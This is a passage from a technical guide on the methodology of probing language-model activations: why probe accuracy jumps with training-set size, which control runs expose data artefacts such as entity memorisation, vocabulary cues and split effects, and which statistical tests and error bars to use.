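Linear discriminant analysis, which for two classes finds the same direction as unpenalised least squares, had its peaks close to n = d, as the formulas predict. It probably peaks more often than the measurements show, because about 15% of the datasets in a curated subset have fewer than 16 features, and any peak in those datasets would come before the first measurement.

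The ridge classifier's results show that a penalty protects a probe only if it is strong enough. Yan and colleagues used the software's default settings throughout. Scaling every feature to the range from 0 to 1 removed most of the peaks, probably because it makes the variances small, so the same λ has more effect. The peaks remained after standardising, which sets the variances to 1 and is common practice for probes.

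Logistic regression, which has a penalty by default in this software, had curves no more irregular than noise could explain. The nearest-class-mean classifier, a close relative of the mass-mean probe, rarely had peaks, but on some datasets its error rose and did not come back down. A probe based on class means can therefore have odd curves when the data don't fit the Gaussian model.

Sudden improvements were rare. Yan and colleagues picked out a few by hand, all from the small neural network, and all disappeared after feature scaling. They traced that network's peaks to the way the software divides the training set into batches. At some training-set sizes, the last batch contains only one or a few examples, and updating on it harms the fit. A probe trained in small batches could show the same fault as isolated bad points at particular values of n.

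These rates are only a rough guide for probes, because activations have thousands of entries and most of these tables have far fewer. Still, they make an untuned or unscaled classifier a more likely explanation for a jump than a real transition.

### Testing whether the probe caused a jump

A researcher who has saved the activations can check all of these explanations without running the model again.

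The penalty λ is the easiest thing to vary. A researcher can refit the whole curve at several fixed values of λ, spaced by factors of ten, from near zero to large enough that the probe behaves like an averaging probe. If the jump is large at small λ and disappears as λ grows, the interpolation threshold caused it.

Another check, which takes little compute, is to fit a mean-difference probe on the same training draws. This probe makes a good comparison because it has no penalty, optimiser or interpolation threshold. If its accuracy rises smoothly through the n where the other probe jumps, the information was already accessible. *Two Speeds of Learning* makes a similar comparison during network training, between each network's own output layer and a freshly fitted, penalised linear probe. In one published case of apparently delayed generalisation on handwritten digits, it attributes the delay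 to unusual training settings, which had degraded the representation and misaligned the output layer. Comparison with a mean-difference probe is inconclusive if the label is an exclusive-or, because then only a non-linear probe can succeed.

To test whether the location of the jump depends on d, the researcher can reduce the number of dimensions by projecting every activation vector onto the same 1,024 random orthogonal directions, then measure the curve again. In the Gaussian baseline, this keeps a quarter of the squared separation, so s falls from 1 to 0.5 and the accuracy ceiling falls from 0.84 to 0.69. The location of the jump is therefore more informative than its height.

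| Probe | Threshold with 4,096 entries | Threshold after projection to 1,024 | Training accuracy below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, no penalty | 4,096 | 1,024 | 100% |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | about 15,000 | about 2,400 | 100% |
| First principal component | 4,096 | 16,384 | about 50% |
| Mean difference | none | none | – |

Before the projection, least squares and the first principal component have the same threshold, and with s = 1 they also have the same accuracy at every n above it. The projection moves their thresholds in opposite directions. The interpolation threshold of least squares falls because there are fewer dimensions, while the threshold of the first principal component rises because the classes are less separated, which makes the class direction harder to find without labels. The mean-difference probe's half-way size rises only from 990 to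 about 1,260.

On real activations, the interpolation threshold depends on how many directions the vectors span, which may be fewer than d. The researcher can count these directions beforehand from the singular values. A sparse probe needs a different check, because a random projection spreads a few important entries over all the new ones. For this check, the researcher can rotate the activations at random while keeping every dimension. The rotation leaves the ridge and mean-difference curves unchanged, as long as the researcher doesn't standardise the entries again afterwards. If the Lasso's early jump disappears after the rotation, the jump depended on the concept being concentrated in a few entries.

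The size of d alone can sometimes rule out an explanation. Wu and Wei's sycophancy curve for the 7B model rose steeply between 316 and 1,000 labels, but the all-layer probe that produced it has 100,352 weights. The rise came at about a hundredth of the nominal interpolation threshold, so crossing that threshold is unlikely to have caused it.

Training error belongs on the same plot as test error. For an unpenalised probe, training error stays at zero up to the interpolation threshold, then rises. If test accuracy begins to climb at the same n, the two changes probably have the same cause. For least squares, the length of w provides further evidence, because in Hastie and colleagues' formulas it grows without limit as n approaches d and shrinks again afterwards. If training error rose above zero well before the jump and the length of w changes smoothly through the jump, interpolation is not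 the explanation.

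## Jumps that come from the data, and the control runs that expose them

Fitting a mean-difference probe rules out many faults in the classifier, but not faults in the data. If the training and test sets share entities, or if a single word gives the label away, any probe can exploit this. Its accuracy then rises with the number of training examples, n, for reasons unrelated to the property under study.

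A control run can reveal when a sudden rise in probe accuracy comes from the data. It repeats the learning curve with the labels, the inputs or the model replaced, while the training-set sizes, draws and tuning stay the same. It should cover the whole curve, because a leak and a real signal usually grow at different rates. A control at a single training-set size can miss a leak or make a real effect look spurious.

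### Memorised entities

Suppose a dataset contains M equally common entities, each with a fixed label, and the training and test sets share them. A probe that only memorises is right whenever a test item's entity appeared in training, and otherwise it guesses. A given entity is absent from n random training examples with a probability of (1 − 1/M)^n, or about e^(−n/M). The share of test items with a familiar entity is therefore 1 − e^(−n/M), and the probe's accuracy is

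1 − ½e^(−n/M).

With M = 1,000, this gives the following curve.

| n | Test items with a familiar entity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.55 |
| 300 | 26% | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.82 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.98 |

The memorisation curve goes from 10% to 90% of its rise as the training-set size n grows 22-fold, compared with about 400-fold for the Gaussian baseline. If each size is 3.16 times the one before, a single step can cover 40% of the rise. A Hill curve with g = 1 allows at most 28%, so memorisation alone produces a jump by that standard.

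On a logarithmic axis, the curve is steepest at n = M, so the location of the jump depends on the number of entities in the dataset, not on the model. A researcher can test for this by rebuilding the dataset with half as many entities. A jump caused by memorisation should then occur at half the original n. In real datasets, the rise covers a wider range of n when some entities are much more common than others.

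Splitting by entity fixes this, as with the conversations in the earlier example. Comparing the curve from this split with one from an ordinary random split shows roughly how much memorisation contributed. A researcher who has only the random split can use the saved predictions to score two groups of test items separately: those whose entity appeared in that training draw and those whose entity did not.

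A split by entity doesn't remove what the entities have in common. If every Norwegian city in a dataset has the same label, a probe can learn the label from Oslo and apply it to Bergen. The split also fails when one entity appears under two spellings.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a control that measures how well a probe can memorise. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag, drawn with about the same frequencies as the real tags, and used that tag wherever the word appeared. No grammatical rule predicts these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and recall its tag.

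They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, much narrower hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real tags, but the wide neural network could have got most of its score by memorising words. The linear probe can also memorise a considerable amount.

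Hewitt and Liang also cut the training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and 400. For parts of speech, this made the neural-network probes more selective and only slightly lowered their accuracy on the real tags, which suggests that the real tags take fewer examples to learn than the random ones. For a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, accuracy on the real labels fell substantially.

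Selectivity therefore depends on n. The control can beat chance only on test words that appeared in training, and the share of such words grows with the training set, as in the entity calculation. As n grows, a probe that relies on a general rule should improve well before the control does. If both improve over the same range of n, the probe may be memorising.

A researcher can adapt the control to a two-class property by giving every entity a random label and recomputing the curve. This works only if the training and test sets share entities. If the split is by entity, the random labels of the test entities are independent of everything in the training set, so expected accuracy is 0.5 at every n, however well the probe memorises.

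*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a control task of this kind can be too easy. The best solution to such a task is a lookup table that guesses the most frequent tag for unfamiliar words. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on its context, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The control could therefore miss a probe that memorises combinations of words.

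The other criticism is that control accuracy does not come only from the probe. Activations encode which word the model is reading, and some make the word easier to recover than others. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompting-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

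Hewitt and Liang's results support this criticism. The same linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second, although its accuracy on the real task was slightly higher on the first layer. A difference in selectivity between two sets of activations may therefore have nothing to do with the probe.

Control labels can depend on any suspected cue, not just word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a reasoning chain will recover the answer. Patching works more often with states from early positions, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can predict only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position,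 which preserves each position's success rate but breaks any other link between state and label.

All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen2.5 7B. Position alone can't explain those scores, but any other cue that varies among states at the same position could.

### Words that give the label away

A probe can succeed by detecting a surface cue, such as a word that appears mostly in harmful requests, instead of the property under study. The control for this is a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words and short phrases in a text, not where they occur. It should use the same sampled training sets as the probe.

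Wu and Wei ran such a classifier in an audit of 26 public safety datasets. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00 on the 14 datasets they could score. They had excluded a 27th dataset, built from a single sycophancy template, because of 53.6% label leakage between its training and test sets. On the same 14 datasets, the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5-7B had a median AUROC of 0.90 after only 32 labels.

These figures compare a word classifier trained on most of each dataset with a probe trained on 32 labels. At equal n, the word classifier may be too weak a control. It can't use the word "counterfeit" until it has seen it in training, whereas a probe that has seen "forged" may already respond to "counterfeit" because the two have similar activations. A flat bag-of-words curve at small n therefore doesn't rule out a vocabulary cue, so it helps to plot the classifier's ceiling as well. A high bag-of-words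 score means that the dataset can't show whether the probe relies on vocabulary.

Minimal pairs remove many of these cues from the data, because the words shared by the two texts are equally common in both classes. In Wu and Wei's general-harm dataset, one request is about which printer makes passable "twenty pound" notes at home, and the harmless version is about "stage money" notes. The two requests have nearly the same topic, tone and length.

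The words that differ can still form a pattern across thousands of pairs. Of these pairs, which Claude wrote, 13,896 more had "never" only in the harmful version than only in the harmless one. For "own", 14,815 more had it only in the harmless version than only in the harmful one. An editing pass roughly halved both imbalances, to 7,377 for "never" and 5,988 for "own", in a dataset of 522,671 pairs.

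At that level, a classifier that called a request harmful whenever it contained "never" would be right only 50.7% of the time. But weak cues can add up, and each takes many labels to learn. They might be another reason the general-harm curve rises so slowly.

Wu and Wei's truth dataset also has leftover cues. For example, the false statement "The given name of Genichi Kawakami is Angelo" looks odd from the spelling alone. A classifier that reads one statement at a time reached an AUROC of 0.85 on the given-name relation and 0.61 on one other test relation. Wu and Wei left both relations in the test set, so anyone studying a jump on this dataset should plot the curve with and without them.

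Some datasets match sentence structure but not vocabulary. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) built datasets for concepts such as ambition and envy by having a language model write a positive and a negative example from the same sentence template. In one pair, the ambitious speaker aims "to reach a million followers" and the other needs "the followers to see this". A probe could easily use words like "million" as cues.

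As one check, Abdelwahab and colleagues probed the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector before the model processes any context. A probe on the last token's embedding scored close to 50%, so the final token didn't reveal the label. An earlier word could still have revealed it, because the last token's embedding contains no information about the words before it. A probe on the average of all the tokens' embeddings would test for that, much like a bag-of-words classifier.

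### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights still passes on information about its input, and a probe trained on enough examples can use it. A researcher can measure the same curve on an untrained copy of the model to separate what training added from what was already in the text.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared trained and untrained LSTMs, a type of network common before transformers. The trained network discussed here is a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences. They trained small neural-network probes on part-of-speech tagging and on supertagging, which assigns each word one of 1,327 detailed grammatical roles. They also scored a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data.

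| Task | Share of probe data | Trained network | Untrained network | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 1% | 94.8% | 74.5% | 81.8% |
| Parts of speech | 10% | 96.1% | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| Parts of speech | 100% | 96.9% | 93.7% | 89.9% |
| Supertags | 1% | 83.9% | 60.9% | 62.3% |
| Supertags | 10% | 90.1% | 77.0% | 68.3% |
| Supertags | 100% | 93.1% | 85.4% | 71.6% |

On parts of speech, the untrained network is only about three points behind the trained one when the probe is trained on all the data. With 1% of the data, it is 20 points behind and does worse than the lookup table. A researcher who ran this control only on the full data could conclude that training the network had added very little.

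The untrained network's part-of-speech accuracy also rises by 19 points as the probe data grows a hundredfold, while the trained network's rises by two. Since the untrained network has learned nothing, a large rise in probe accuracy is not by itself evidence of an emerging representation.

Zhang and Bowman suggest that with enough data, the probe identifies the neighbouring words from the untrained activations and memorises which tags go with which combinations. They tested part of this explanation by training probes to identify nearby words. Probes on the untrained networks did better than probes on any trained one.

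Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can understate or overstate what training added. A probe can score about the same on both even when the trained network has learned a great deal. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo and only 20.6 on the untrained network. A probe on the trained network can also reach its ceiling with fewer examples for reasons unrelated to the property, because training changes how much the activations vary along each direction, and this affects the half-way size of any curve.

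Exclusive-or labels particularly need this control. A linear probe stays at chance on such a label if the activations simply add the two features together. Any non-linear layer changes that, even with random weights. Let a and b be the features, each +1 or −1. Suppose a unit outputs max(0, ua + vb + z), where u and v are random weights and z is the contribution of everything else in the input, which is normal with standard deviation σ. When u and v are small compared with σ, the unit's average output includes the terms

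(u/2)·a and about (0.4uv/σ)·ab.

The product ab is −1 exactly when the features differ, so the layer has made the exclusive-or linearly accessible without any training. However, if each feature contributes a tenth as much as the rest of the input, the exclusive-or separates its classes only about 8% as widely as a single feature does. In the Gaussian baseline, its half-way size would be roughly 150 times that of a single feature. A researcher could easily mistake this late rise for the emergence of a more abstract representation.

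Whether a jump comes from the data matters for the debate over whether LLaMA-2-13B represents the exclusive-or of arbitrary features. One set of experiments used the exclusive-or of two features, whether a text contained "true" or "false" and whether it ended in "banana" or "shed", and tested both the original network and a copy with reset weights. If probe accuracy also rises on the reset copy, the rise on the original does not by itself show that the model learned to compute the combination.

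### Scores below chance

A probe with no information about the label should average 0.5 accuracy on balanced classes, but in small datasets it can score much lower because a balanced pool makes the training and test labels depend on each other. Suppose a pool has 50 positive and 50 negative examples. Holding out one positive leaves 49 positives and 50 negatives for training, so a probe that has learned only which class is more common predicts "negative" and gets the test item wrong. If the researcher holds out each item in turn, the probe's accuracy is 0.

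An ordinary 80/20 split has a weaker version of the same problem. Any excess of positives in the training set means an equal shortage in the test set. For a balanced pool of N examples, a probe that always predicts the more common training class has an expected accuracy of about

0.5 − 0.8/√N.

Accuracy is 0.38 for a pool of 40, 0.42 for 100, 0.475 for 1,000 and 0.49 for 10,000. If the researcher grows the pool and splits it again at each size, accuracy rises by 11 points even though the probe learns nothing about the property. The rise looks like learning on a plot whose accuracy axis starts at the lowest value.

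The simplest control is a classifier that ignores the activations and always predicts the majority class in its training set. If its curve rises towards 0.5 along with the probe's, the split caused the rise. Fixing equal numbers of each class in both the training and test sets removes the problem. So does computing AUROC within a single test set, since a constant prediction always gives 0.5. Pooling scores from several splits can bring it back.

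A large dataset can have the same fault inside small groups. Suppose it includes five true and five false statements about India, and a random split puts two of the ten in the test set. There is a 44% chance that both have the same label. The training statements about India then have a five-to-three majority for the opposite label, and a probe that predicts the more common training label for India gets both test statements wrong. Otherwise the training labels are tied and the probe guesses. Its expected accuracy on India is 0.28, regardless of how many other countries the dataset covers. If the groups are minimal pairs and the split separates the two members of each pair, the probe's accuracy falls to 0.

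This probably explains why a few probes scored well below 50% in earlier exclusive-or experiments on LLaMA-2-13B. Those experiments used 1,500 statements about cities and 1,500 negated versions, with 80% of each set, or 2,400 examples in total, used for training. Each activation had 5,120 entries, more than the number of training examples, so the probes could fit almost any labelling, including accidental associations with a country. The later experiments used 10,000 inputs, partly to check that the low scores would not recur.

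With a fixed test set, this fault can make accuracy dip and then climb. At small n, the training set has too few statements about any one country for the probe to learn which label is more common for it, so the probe scores about 0.5. With more data, accuracy falls as the probe learns the misleading associations, then rises once there is enough data to learn the real property. The rise is real, but part of it only recovers the accuracy lost in the dip.

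A lookup table that gives each entity its majority label from the training set is a good control. If it scores above 0.5, the split lets a probe benefit from memorising entities, and if it scores below 0.5, memorising them lowers its accuracy. Splitting by entity prevents both problems. Drawing the training and test sets independently, with replacement, also removes the negative dependence, but some items then appear in both sets.

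### Rare subgroups that arrive late

A probe may be unable to classify one kind of example until its training set contains some. If that kind makes up a share p of the pool, the probability that n random examples include at least one is about 1 − e^(−np). This is the entity formula with 1/p in place of M. For p = 0.1%, the probability is 10% at n = 100, 63% at 1,000 and 95% at 3,000.

The effect on the curve depends on how common the subgroup is in the test set. Suppose the test set gives equal weight to ten kinds of conversation, one of which makes up 0.1% of the training pool. If a few examples of that kind take the probe from chance to perfect accuracy on it, overall accuracy jumps by five points. The jump comes at a different n in each training draw, so the curve averaged over draws rises more gradually.

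Wu and Wei's jailbreak dataset has subgroups of this sort. One row in five hides its request with one of four encodings, such as reversed word order or digits in place of letters. If the four were equally common, a random draw of 32 rows would miss any given encoding about 19% of the time. The probe may need only a few plain-text examples to classify most of the test set, and may improve on the encoded requests later.

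The lookup table in Zhang and Bowman's experiments learns only each word's most common tag, but its part-of-speech accuracy still rises from 81.8% to 89.9% as the training set covers more words and gives better counts for them.

File order can make late coverage much more abrupt. Of the 31 sources of Wu and Wei's general-harm requests, the largest supplied 140,406 pairs and the smallest 15. If the file listed one source after another and a researcher took the first n rows instead of a random sample, a new kind of request would enter the training set at a specific n. Accuracy would then jump at the same n in every run, so repeating the experiment without shuffling would not reveal that file order was the cause.

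To check for late coverage, the researcher can score each subgroup separately and plot its accuracy against the number of training examples from that subgroup. If rare and common subgroups improve at similar counts, coverage probably explains the delay. The researcher can also rerun the curve with every subgroup equally represented at each n. Both checks require subgroup labels, so they can miss a subgroup that nobody has thought to label.

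### Confounds present in both training and test data

Shuffling the labels establishes the chance level, but it cannot show which link between activations and labels a probe was using, because it breaks all of them. If a cue predicts the label equally well in the training and test data, the probe succeeds with the real labels and fails with the shuffled ones, which shows only that something in the activations predicts the label.

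In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a robot-control model called π0.5 to predict how much of a task remained. Neural-network probes of several sizes did far better with real labels than with shuffled ones, and a linear probe on the same layer explained 95% of the variance in progress. But when the researchers changed the instruction from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" and kept the images the same, the linear probe's output barely changed. Its predictions probably depended on the images alone.

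Bhardwaj and colleagues then added swapped instructions to the training data, labelled as having the whole task still to do, and trained a new probe on a later layer. The new probe did respond to the swap, but it explained only 33% of the variance on the original data. Some of that loss came from the change of layer and from the approximate labels for swapped instructions.

To check whether a jump in a learning curve comes from a cue in the data, the researcher can score every saved probe on both the ordinary test set and a second one in which the suspected cue and the property disagree. If accuracy jumps on the ordinary set but stays flat or falls on the second, the probe has learned the cue. This control works only for cues that the researcher has thought of and can vary separately from the property.

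Sometimes the confound is a quantity that the model already outputs. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained linear probes to predict a language model's loss on each token, which is high when the model gave the correct token a low probability. An obvious shortcut for a probe is to read the model's confidence, the highest probability the model gives to any token, from the activations. This would give a monitoring system no information that it couldn't get from the output.

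Carmichael measured how much of the probe's signal remained after controlling for confidence and the length of the activation vector. The method converts all the values to ranks, subtracts what confidence and length predict from both the probe score and the loss, and correlates the remainders. On GPT-2, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289, a drop of 43.8%, which was the smallest among the 14 models tested. The average drop was 60.3% and the largest was 75.8%.

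The result depends on which confounds the control includes. Adding the entropy of the output probabilities, which measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible outputs, reduced the GPT-2 correlation further, to 0.211. A control can also remove too much. A model might be less confident in a statement because it represents the statement as false, and controlling for confidence would then discard part of the signal that a truth probe should find. The control may also remove a smaller share of the correlation for properties other than loss, since loss and confidence are unusually closely related.

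A controlled score can also rise late as the training set grows. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose activations have 896 entries, Carmichael varied the probe's training set from 150 to 1,000 tokens per entry. Up to 450 tokens per entry, or about 400,000 tokens in total, the controlled correlation stayed near the level of random and shuffled probes. Above 600 per entry, or about 540,000 in total, it had reached its normal value. The low scores varied little between random seeds, but the seeds change only the probe's starting weights, so this agreement is only weak evidence that the training set was large enough.

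This rise comes hundreds of times later than any interpolation threshold. It is also too late for the simple Gaussian baseline, in which a signal that needed 500 examples per entry to get half-way would have an accuracy ceiling of about 51%. Very unequal activation variances or repetition among neighbouring tokens could delay the rise. Optimisation could also explain it. If the probes ran for Carmichael's standard 20 epochs with 4,096 tokens per update, the number of updates grew from about 660 at the smallest size to 4,400 at the largest. Rerunning the sweep with the same number of updates at every size would show whether the extra tokens mattered.

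## Chance level and error bars at one sample size

Even when the control runs show no problems, a probe whose true accuracy is 50% will sometimes score above 50% on a limited number of test items, and a probe trained on an unusually favorable sample will score higher than a typical one. Each point on a learning curve therefore needs an error bar, and a claim that the point is above chance needs a statistical test.

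### Test items and training draws

The accuracy measured at one training-set size n has two sources of error. The test set is a sample, so a probe that would classify 67% of all possible items correctly may score 60% or 73% on a particular test set of 60 items. The training set is also a sample, so another draw of n examples would produce a different probe.

For N independent test items and a true accuracy of a, the test set contributes a(1 − a)/N to the variance of the measured accuracy. Suppose probes trained on n examples have an average accuracy of 0.67, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between training draws. With 60 test items, the standard error from the test set is 6.1 points, and including the variation between training draws raises it to 6.8 points.

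Averaging over 20 training draws cuts the error from the draws to 0.7 points. It reduces the test-set error much less, because all 20 probes are tested on the same 60 items. That error shrinks only to the extent that different probes miss different items. A larger test set reduces the test-set error but not the variation between draws.

### The binomial test

On a balanced test set, a probe that guesses has a 50% chance of being right on each item. The binomial test's one-sided p-value is the probability that guessing would give at least as many correct answers as the probe got. With 40 items, the p-value is 0.077 for 25 correct answers and 0.040 for 26, so a probe needs at least 26 (65%) to be significant at the 5% level. With 1,000 items, it needs at least 527 (52.7%).

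According to Discover's *Machine Learning*, Combrisson and Jerbi recommended in 2015 that neuroscientists judge classifiers of brain signals against such thresholds, which depend on sample size, instead of against theoretical chance. They published a look-up table for this.

The binomial formula also gives an error bar. When the true accuracy is 75% and the test set has 100 items, 90% of measured accuracies fall within about 7 points of 75%. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) calls this a best case, because it assumes independent items and ignores variation from training. When Varoquaux compared cross-validated accuracies on brain scans with accuracies on large held-out sets, the equivalent range was at least 10 points either way.

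The binomial test can be badly wrong when test items are not independent. Suppose 1,000 test messages come from 100 conversations, all ten messages in a conversation share a label, and the probe gives all ten the same prediction. The test set then has only 100 independent items. A probe that guesses would reach the 52.7% threshold about 31% of the time instead of 5%, and the correct threshold is 59%. Real messages in a conversation are usually less alike. If the correlation between correct answers within a conversation is 0.3, the 1,000 messages give about as much information as 270 independent ones.

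The binomial test accounts only for the error that comes from having a finite test set. A small p-value indicates that this particular probe does better than guessing, but a probe trained on another sample of the same size might not.

### Shuffling the labels

A label-permutation test repeats the whole analysis on data in which the labels are random. The researcher shuffles the labels, retrains the probe, scores it against the shuffled test labels, and does this perhaps 999 times. The p-value is

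(1 + number of shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffled runs).

With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. Ojala and Garriga (2010) use this kind of test in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* to assess whether a classifier has found real class structure in the data.

Every shuffled run includes training, so the test allows for the variation that training adds when there is nothing to learn. It also allows for odd results caused by the splits, such as accuracy below chance. *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience* (Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) discusses such rates in small samples with weak effects. If the researcher's splits produce them, they will also appear in the shuffled runs.

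When items are dependent, the researcher has to shuffle whole groups. If all messages in a conversation share a label, the researcher should shuffle the labels among conversations and give every message its conversation's new label. For minimal pairs, the researcher can toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its two labels. Shuffling message by message breaks up the groups and makes the chance distribution too narrow. In the example with 100 conversations, it would give a threshold close to the false one of 52.7%.

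Group-wise shuffling also shows when a dataset has too few groups. With four conversations, two for each label, there are only six ways to assign the labels, so the p-value cannot be below 1/6.

Each shuffled run must repeat every choice the researcher made using the scores. Varoquaux shows how much these choices matter when data are scarce. He took brain scans of a person viewing faces or places and inverted the labels in every other session, so that the expected accuracy was 50%. He ran almost 50 standard combinations of classifier and preprocessing. With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. The highest score was 57% with six sessions and 71% with four.

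Choosing a probe's layer by its test score carries the same risk. If 32 layers contained no information and their probes' errors were independent, the best probe would get about 38 of 60 test items right on average, enough to pass a binomial test. Probes on neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real bias is smaller. A permutation test accounts for this bias if it selects the best layer again in every shuffled run.

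The test works with any score, so it is useful when positives are rare and chance accuracy isn't 50%. With 1,000 independent test items, an AUROC has to exceed about 0.53 to beat chance if half the items are positive, and about 0.55 if only 10% are.

According to the scikit-learn documentation, a high p-value may mean that the classifier could not use the structure in the data, as when a linear probe is trained on an exclusive-or. The documentation also notes that even weak structure can produce a low p-value, so the p-value does not measure how well the probe works.

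### Repeated splits of the same data

Researchers often split a small dataset at random into training and test sets, train and score a probe, and repeat with new splits to get J scores. They then divide the standard deviation of the scores by √J to get a standard error. This formula is valid only for independent scores, and these are dependent because the splits reuse the same examples.

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, derived a correction. Suppose each score has variance σ² and any two scores have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J), so it never falls below ρσ², however many splits the researcher adds. The variance observed among the scores is also too small, because on average it equals σ²(1 − ρ). To get the variance of the average, the researcher should therefore multiply the observed variance by

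1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ).

The correlation is hard to estimate from the data. Nadeau and Bengio approximate it by n_test/(n_train + n_test), the share of the dataset in each test set, and the factor becomes

1/J + n_test/n_train.

For ten repeats of an 80/20 split, the corrected formula multiplies the variance of the scores by 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35, compared with 0.10 in the usual formula. This makes the error bar √3.5, or about 1.9, times as long. If the scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error is 2.4 points instead of 1.3. With 100 repeats, the usual formula gives 0.4 points and the corrected one still gives 2.0.

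Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction on 500 small datasets of 300 examples each, sampled from a larger letter-recognition dataset. They compared a classification tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier, using tests that should have given false positives 10% of the time. The uncorrected test on repeated splits gave false positives far more often than that. The corrected test's rate was close to 10% or slightly below when each split used 90% of the data for training. Going beyond 15 splits added little power.

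The approximation for ρ can be too high or too low because it assumes that an item's score depends on the item and on n_train, but not on which examples were in the training set. The formula also applies only when each split divides one dataset into two parts. If a learning curve uses a separate, fixed test set of 10,000 messages, n_test/n_train is about 312 at n = 32, which is meaningless in this formula.

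A binomial test on pooled cross-validation results has a related problem. Under guessing, these accuracies have the right average but not the binomial variance, according to teaching slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH). The slides offer the permutation test as an alternative.

In *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of 359 hand-labelled tweets. Over 50 random splits, each with 300 tweets for training and 59 for testing, they reported an accuracy of 86.3% with a standard error of 0.55 points. The corrected factor is 1/50 + 59/300 = 0.217, which more than triples the standard error, to 1.8 points. The binomial formula for 359 test items gives the same figure, as expected, because practically every tweet serves as a test item over 50 splits.

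Vargas and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 on 20,000 automatically labelled tweets. Averaged over ten runs, it scored 84.1% on the 359 hand-labelled tweets. They concluded from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test (p = 0.007) that the probe was statistically better. That test treats all the runs as independent and responds to any difference between two distributions, including in their spread. The probe's scores were bound to be more spread out because each was computed from 59 tweets instead of 359. The gap of 2.2 points is only 1.2 times the probe's corrected standard error. Comparing the two methods' predictions tweet by tweet would be a better test.

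### Resampling draws and test groups together

With a fixed test set and saved predictions, a bootstrap can account for both sources of error without retraining. It treats the observed draws and test groups as stand-ins for all those the researcher might have had.

Suppose the researcher has 20 training draws at one n, each scored on 10,000 messages from 1,000 conversations. For each bootstrap repeat, the researcher

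1. picks 20 of the draws at random, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all;
2. picks 1,000 conversations in the same way, keeping all ten messages of each;
3. scores every picked draw on the picked conversations and averages the 20 scores.

After 2,000 repeats, the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of these averages is a 95% interval.

Resampling only the draws or only the conversations gives an interval that is too short. Suppose the average accuracy is 0.67, the standard deviation between draws is 3 points, and the correlation within conversations is 0.3. The draws then contribute a standard error of 0.7 points and the conversations up to 0.9, for a combined standard error of about 1.1 points. A bootstrap that ignored the draws and treated the 10,000 messages as independent would give about 0.5.

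The bootstrap needs a reasonable number of draws. With three, as in Wu and Wei's experiments, it understates the variance between draws by a third on average, and one resample in nine contains the same draw three times. With 20 draws, it understates the variance by 5% on average. The bootstrap also can't correct for the overlap between large training sets drawn from the same pool.

### Two probes on the same test items

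Two probes scored on the same items tend to find the same items hard, so comparing their separate error bars wastes information. McNemar's test avoids this. Let b be the number that only the first probe gets right and c the number that only the second gets right. If the two are equally accurate, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other, so b − c has a mean of 0 and a variance of b + c. The test statistic is

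(b − c)² / (b + c),

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

The formula requires counts, but *On the data requirements of probing* gives it with proportions of the test set, which makes the statistic too small by a factor of N. When b + c is below about 25, an exact binomial test on the disagreements is more reliable than the 3.84 threshold.

DeLong's test, which DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published in 1988, does the same job for AUROC. For each positive item, the researcher computes the share of negative items that the probe scores below it. For each negative item, the researcher computes the share of positive items scored above it. The average of either set of shares is the AUROC. Subtracting one probe's shares from the other's gives a difference D for every item, and the variance of the difference in AUROC is approximately

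Var(D over positives) / number of positives + Var(D over negatives) / number of negatives.

Dividing the difference in AUROC by the square root of this variance gives a standard normal z-score. If each class has 500 items and D has a standard deviation of 0.2 in both, the standard error is 0.013, and an AUROC difference of 0.03 has a p-value of about 0.02.

DeLong's test, like McNemar's, assumes independent items and treats the two probes as fixed. When items are grouped or there are several training draws, the researcher can bootstrap the difference between the probes' scores, scoring both probes on the same resampled conversations.

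### The first significant size is not an emergence point

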